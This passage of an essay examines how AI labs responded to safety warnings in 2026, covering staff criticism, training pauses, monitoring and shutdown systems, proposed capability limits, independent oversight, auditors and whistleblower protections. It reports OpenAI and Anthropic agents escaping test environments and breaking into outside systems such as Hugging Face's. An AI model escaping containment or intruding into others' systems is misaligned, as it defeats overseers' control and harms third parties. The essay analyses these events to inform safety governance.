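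Neither company immediately responded to Fortune's reporters for *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), but Anthropic had recently said it was acting to put safety before speed when the two conflicted. Hubinger publicly agreed with Coxon and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe and was "not clearly on track" to have one. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a personal blog post, quotes Amodei as saying that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

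This reaction was good in one respect, because a senior employee could contradict the company's public confidence and keep his job. But if Coxon and Hubinger are right, Anthropic's staff could already say that the work was dangerous, and saying so did not give them a way to make the work safe.

David Robinson, who led work on transparency in OpenAI's safety team, left soon afterwards and explained why in *The Atlantic*. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants* (Constantin, 2026) reports his view that OpenAI had "thrived by trial and error" but could not safely continue that way. He thought that his colleagues worked hard and tried to make good choices, but that the company took too little care as it "sprints from one launch to the next". He wanted it to learn from nuclear plants, which use layers of backup and slow planning so that one mistake cannot cause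 a disaster. OpenAI replied that it was tightening the security of its research systems, improving its monitoring and working more with outside testers.

Robinson's criticism resembles Vaughan's account of NASA, since an organisation that has always recovered from its mistakes may expect to recover from the next one. Frequent launches at OpenAI could produce this attitude even if nobody there believed AGI was near.

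If safety-minded staff answer Bengio's call to leave, their lab loses some of the people most likely to report problems.

### When OpenAI stopped

OpenAI slowed down several times in the second half of 2026. In July, during an internal test of hacking ability, its AI agents escaped the environment meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately paused research in which its most advanced models could run code or use tools with internet access. For two weeks, it also stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, on the newest models it planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August.

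OpenAI did more than it needed to if it wanted only good publicity from these measures. It estimates that monitoring its models takes about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors, and says that the new security work caused "great cost and delays" to its research.

OpenAI also acted on an earlier promise. Its *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development, as well as before release, for any model that reaches a "critical" level of danger. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had critical hacking abilities. It slowed work on the model, as the framework required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

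This promise was easier to keep than the other two. OpenAI could provide the safeguards on its own, and they didn't hold the company back for long, since it released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the announcement. The framework also lets OpenAI adjust the safeguards it requires if a rival releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable safeguards.

TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that a research model got out of a restricted training environment on 20 September when the control that should have stopped it failed. OpenAI then paused all training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October. This response was broader than the measures it took in August, which had not been enough. Around the end of the pause, OpenAI shelved the launch of a new version of Astra that had failed its safety tests.

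OpenAI next tried to set conditions for training in advance. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that labs should have to document the safety of every frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. Ideally they would write a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument about how much risk a system poses. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. OpenAI calls them an aspiration for AI, because each new level of capability can bring unexpected behaviour. An engineer who certifies a reactor knows much more about how it will behave than an AI lab knows about a new model.

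In November OpenAI introduced Control Room, a system for tracking and stopping AI workloads. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) reports that Control Room can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without an internet connection, and work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

### Calls for agreed limits

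Some lab leaders began asking for restraint in the same week they said AGI was arriving. On 6 September, three days after the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed "for much longer". *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) also quotes him as saying that racing at all costs "seems absurd once one internalizes the seriousness of the stakes". This is the effect Russell hoped for, that taking success seriously would make researchers more careful.

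On 30 November Altman and Brockman proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI could exceed human abilities. Labs would have to show that they had enough safeguards before crossing each threshold, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. The two wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than lose human control over the future. Brockman had told Musk almost the same thing in 2018, so his view on this does not seem to have changed as AGI came closer.

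Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the proposal does not set the first limit, name anyone to check that labs comply or provide a penalty for breaking the rules. OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. But reinforcement learning can make a model better at hacking without making it better at predicting text, so a limit on perplexity alone could miss the kind of ability that led OpenAI to slow down in August.

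There are also political and commercial reasons to be cautious about these proposals. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the country could not pause because "the Chinese won't pause". Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, said technology companies have often asked for one thing in public while paying lobbyists to seek the opposite. A shared limit would also suit a company near the front by slowing the rivals trying to overtake it. The proposal could still be sincere, since the race models suggest that even a selfless lab would want its rivals to slow down too.

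### Did events matter more than beliefs?

Most of the precautions in 2026 followed accidents, test results or public criticism. Altman called AGI very close in July, but OpenAI's monitoring at the time did not cover all the training in which models used tools. The company would probably have closed this gap before the Hugging Face incident if believing that AGI was near had been enough to make it careful. xAI's safety record also did not improve as Musk's hopes for Grok 5 rose.

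Anthropic's response supports the same explanation. Anthropic and OpenAI announced about a week apart that their models had broken out of tests and into real computer systems, and both paused some of their evaluations. Anthropic has long presented itself as the more careful of the two, so their similar responses probably had more to do with the similar accidents than with their founders' beliefs.

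Altman was also alarmed more by one real accident than by years of expecting AGI. In Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), he says that he has had almost a decade to get ready for powerful AI, but describes the July incident as OpenAI's biggest single wake-up call.

Other pressures were also growing. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported on 11 September that Altman had talked to his staff about a joint pause after resignations, viral warnings and disclosures about the escaped agents. OpenAI was then so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new customers for its $200-a-month plan. Pausing some training may have hurt OpenAI less than usual if it freed chips for existing customers. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and another accident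 could have lowered the price of those shares.

Legal requirements may explain some of the safety documents, but a duty to publish a plan cannot explain a two-week halt in training. California, New York and the European Union have begun to require frontier developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, and OpenAI has written a separate framework to show how its practices fit the Californian and European rules.

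Beliefs probably still influenced how the labs understood the events. An executive who thought of AI as an ordinary tool could have treated the July incident as a routine security failure, fixed the flaw and carried on. OpenAI treated it as a warning about future models. The rule that slowed Astra also existed because people at OpenAI had imagined years earlier that a model might become that dangerous. Most likely, belief in powerful AI led people to write rules and take warnings seriously, but it usually took an accident or a test result to make them stop.

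### Giving someone else the power to stop

If researchers who expect AGI soon are reluctant to delay it, one remedy is to give people outside the project the power to stop it. OpenAI has done this only in part. Under its Preparedness Framework, a group of company leaders recommends safeguards, but top management can reject the recommendations, with a board committee overseeing the decision. Such a committee may find it difficult to overrule a determined chief executive, since OpenAI's board removed Altman in 2023 but could not keep him out.

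Suppose that a project's leaders would halt for 60% of real problems and an independent safety officer for 80%, and that they make their mistakes independently. If either can halt the work, the lab misses 0.4 × 0.2, or 8%, of the problems. If the leaders can overrule the officer and always do when they disagree, the lab misses 40%, the same as with no officer. Letting either halt the work also causes more false alarms. If each would halt unnecessarily 10% of the time, the lab would do so 19% of the time.

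After the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, investigators recommended a similar separation. They wanted NASA to create an independent technical authority that would decide on all exceptions to safety requirements and have no responsibility for schedules or costs. An AI lab could give its safety officer a separate budget and pay that doesn't depend on launches.

OpenAI's rule for serious alerts is a useful step in this direction. When its monitoring finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. The company expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. This puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue, whereas the Challenger engineers felt that they had to prove the danger. But the rule covers only security breaches. The decision to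 resume may also matter more than the decision to stop, because a lab that can halt a model in 35 seconds can also restart it before anyone understands what went wrong.

### Auditors and whistleblowers

Outside auditors can find problems that confident insiders overlook. In September, VandeHei and Allen (2026) complained in *Behind the Curtain* that American labs were racing towards superintelligence with no required oversight and largely decided for themselves when to report worrying behaviour. In November, OpenAI let Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce begin working inside the company to assess its models and safeguards. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on discussions with employees, conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. The assessors have much more access than outsiders usually get, but OpenAI chose them and could decide not to invite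 them back.

An experiment in India suggests that it matters who chooses and pays auditors. Factories in the state of Gujarat normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In an experiment reported in 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories then polluted less. The danger from a new AI model is much harder to measure than smoke, so an AI auditor may have even more room to please a client. A regulator could solve part of this problem by choosing the auditors and charging the labs. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* favors stronger public institutions that would evaluate models before release and support independent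 assessments.

Whistleblowers can report problems that an auditor doesn't know to look for. A California law that took effect in January 2026 bars frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who warn the authorities about catastrophic dangers. The largest developers must also let these employees report anonymously inside the company. But the law protects employees whose job is to assess or manage such risks, so it may not cover a researcher like Coxon, who trained models. AI labs also have no equivalent of NASA's reporting system for pilots, which collects reports of everyday mistakes from the whole industry and shares the lessons without naming the people involved.

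Protecting whistleblowers helps most when a company is hiding a danger. Coxon and Hubinger publicly described the danger they saw, and Amodei largely agreed with Coxon, but Anthropic kept developing frontier models.
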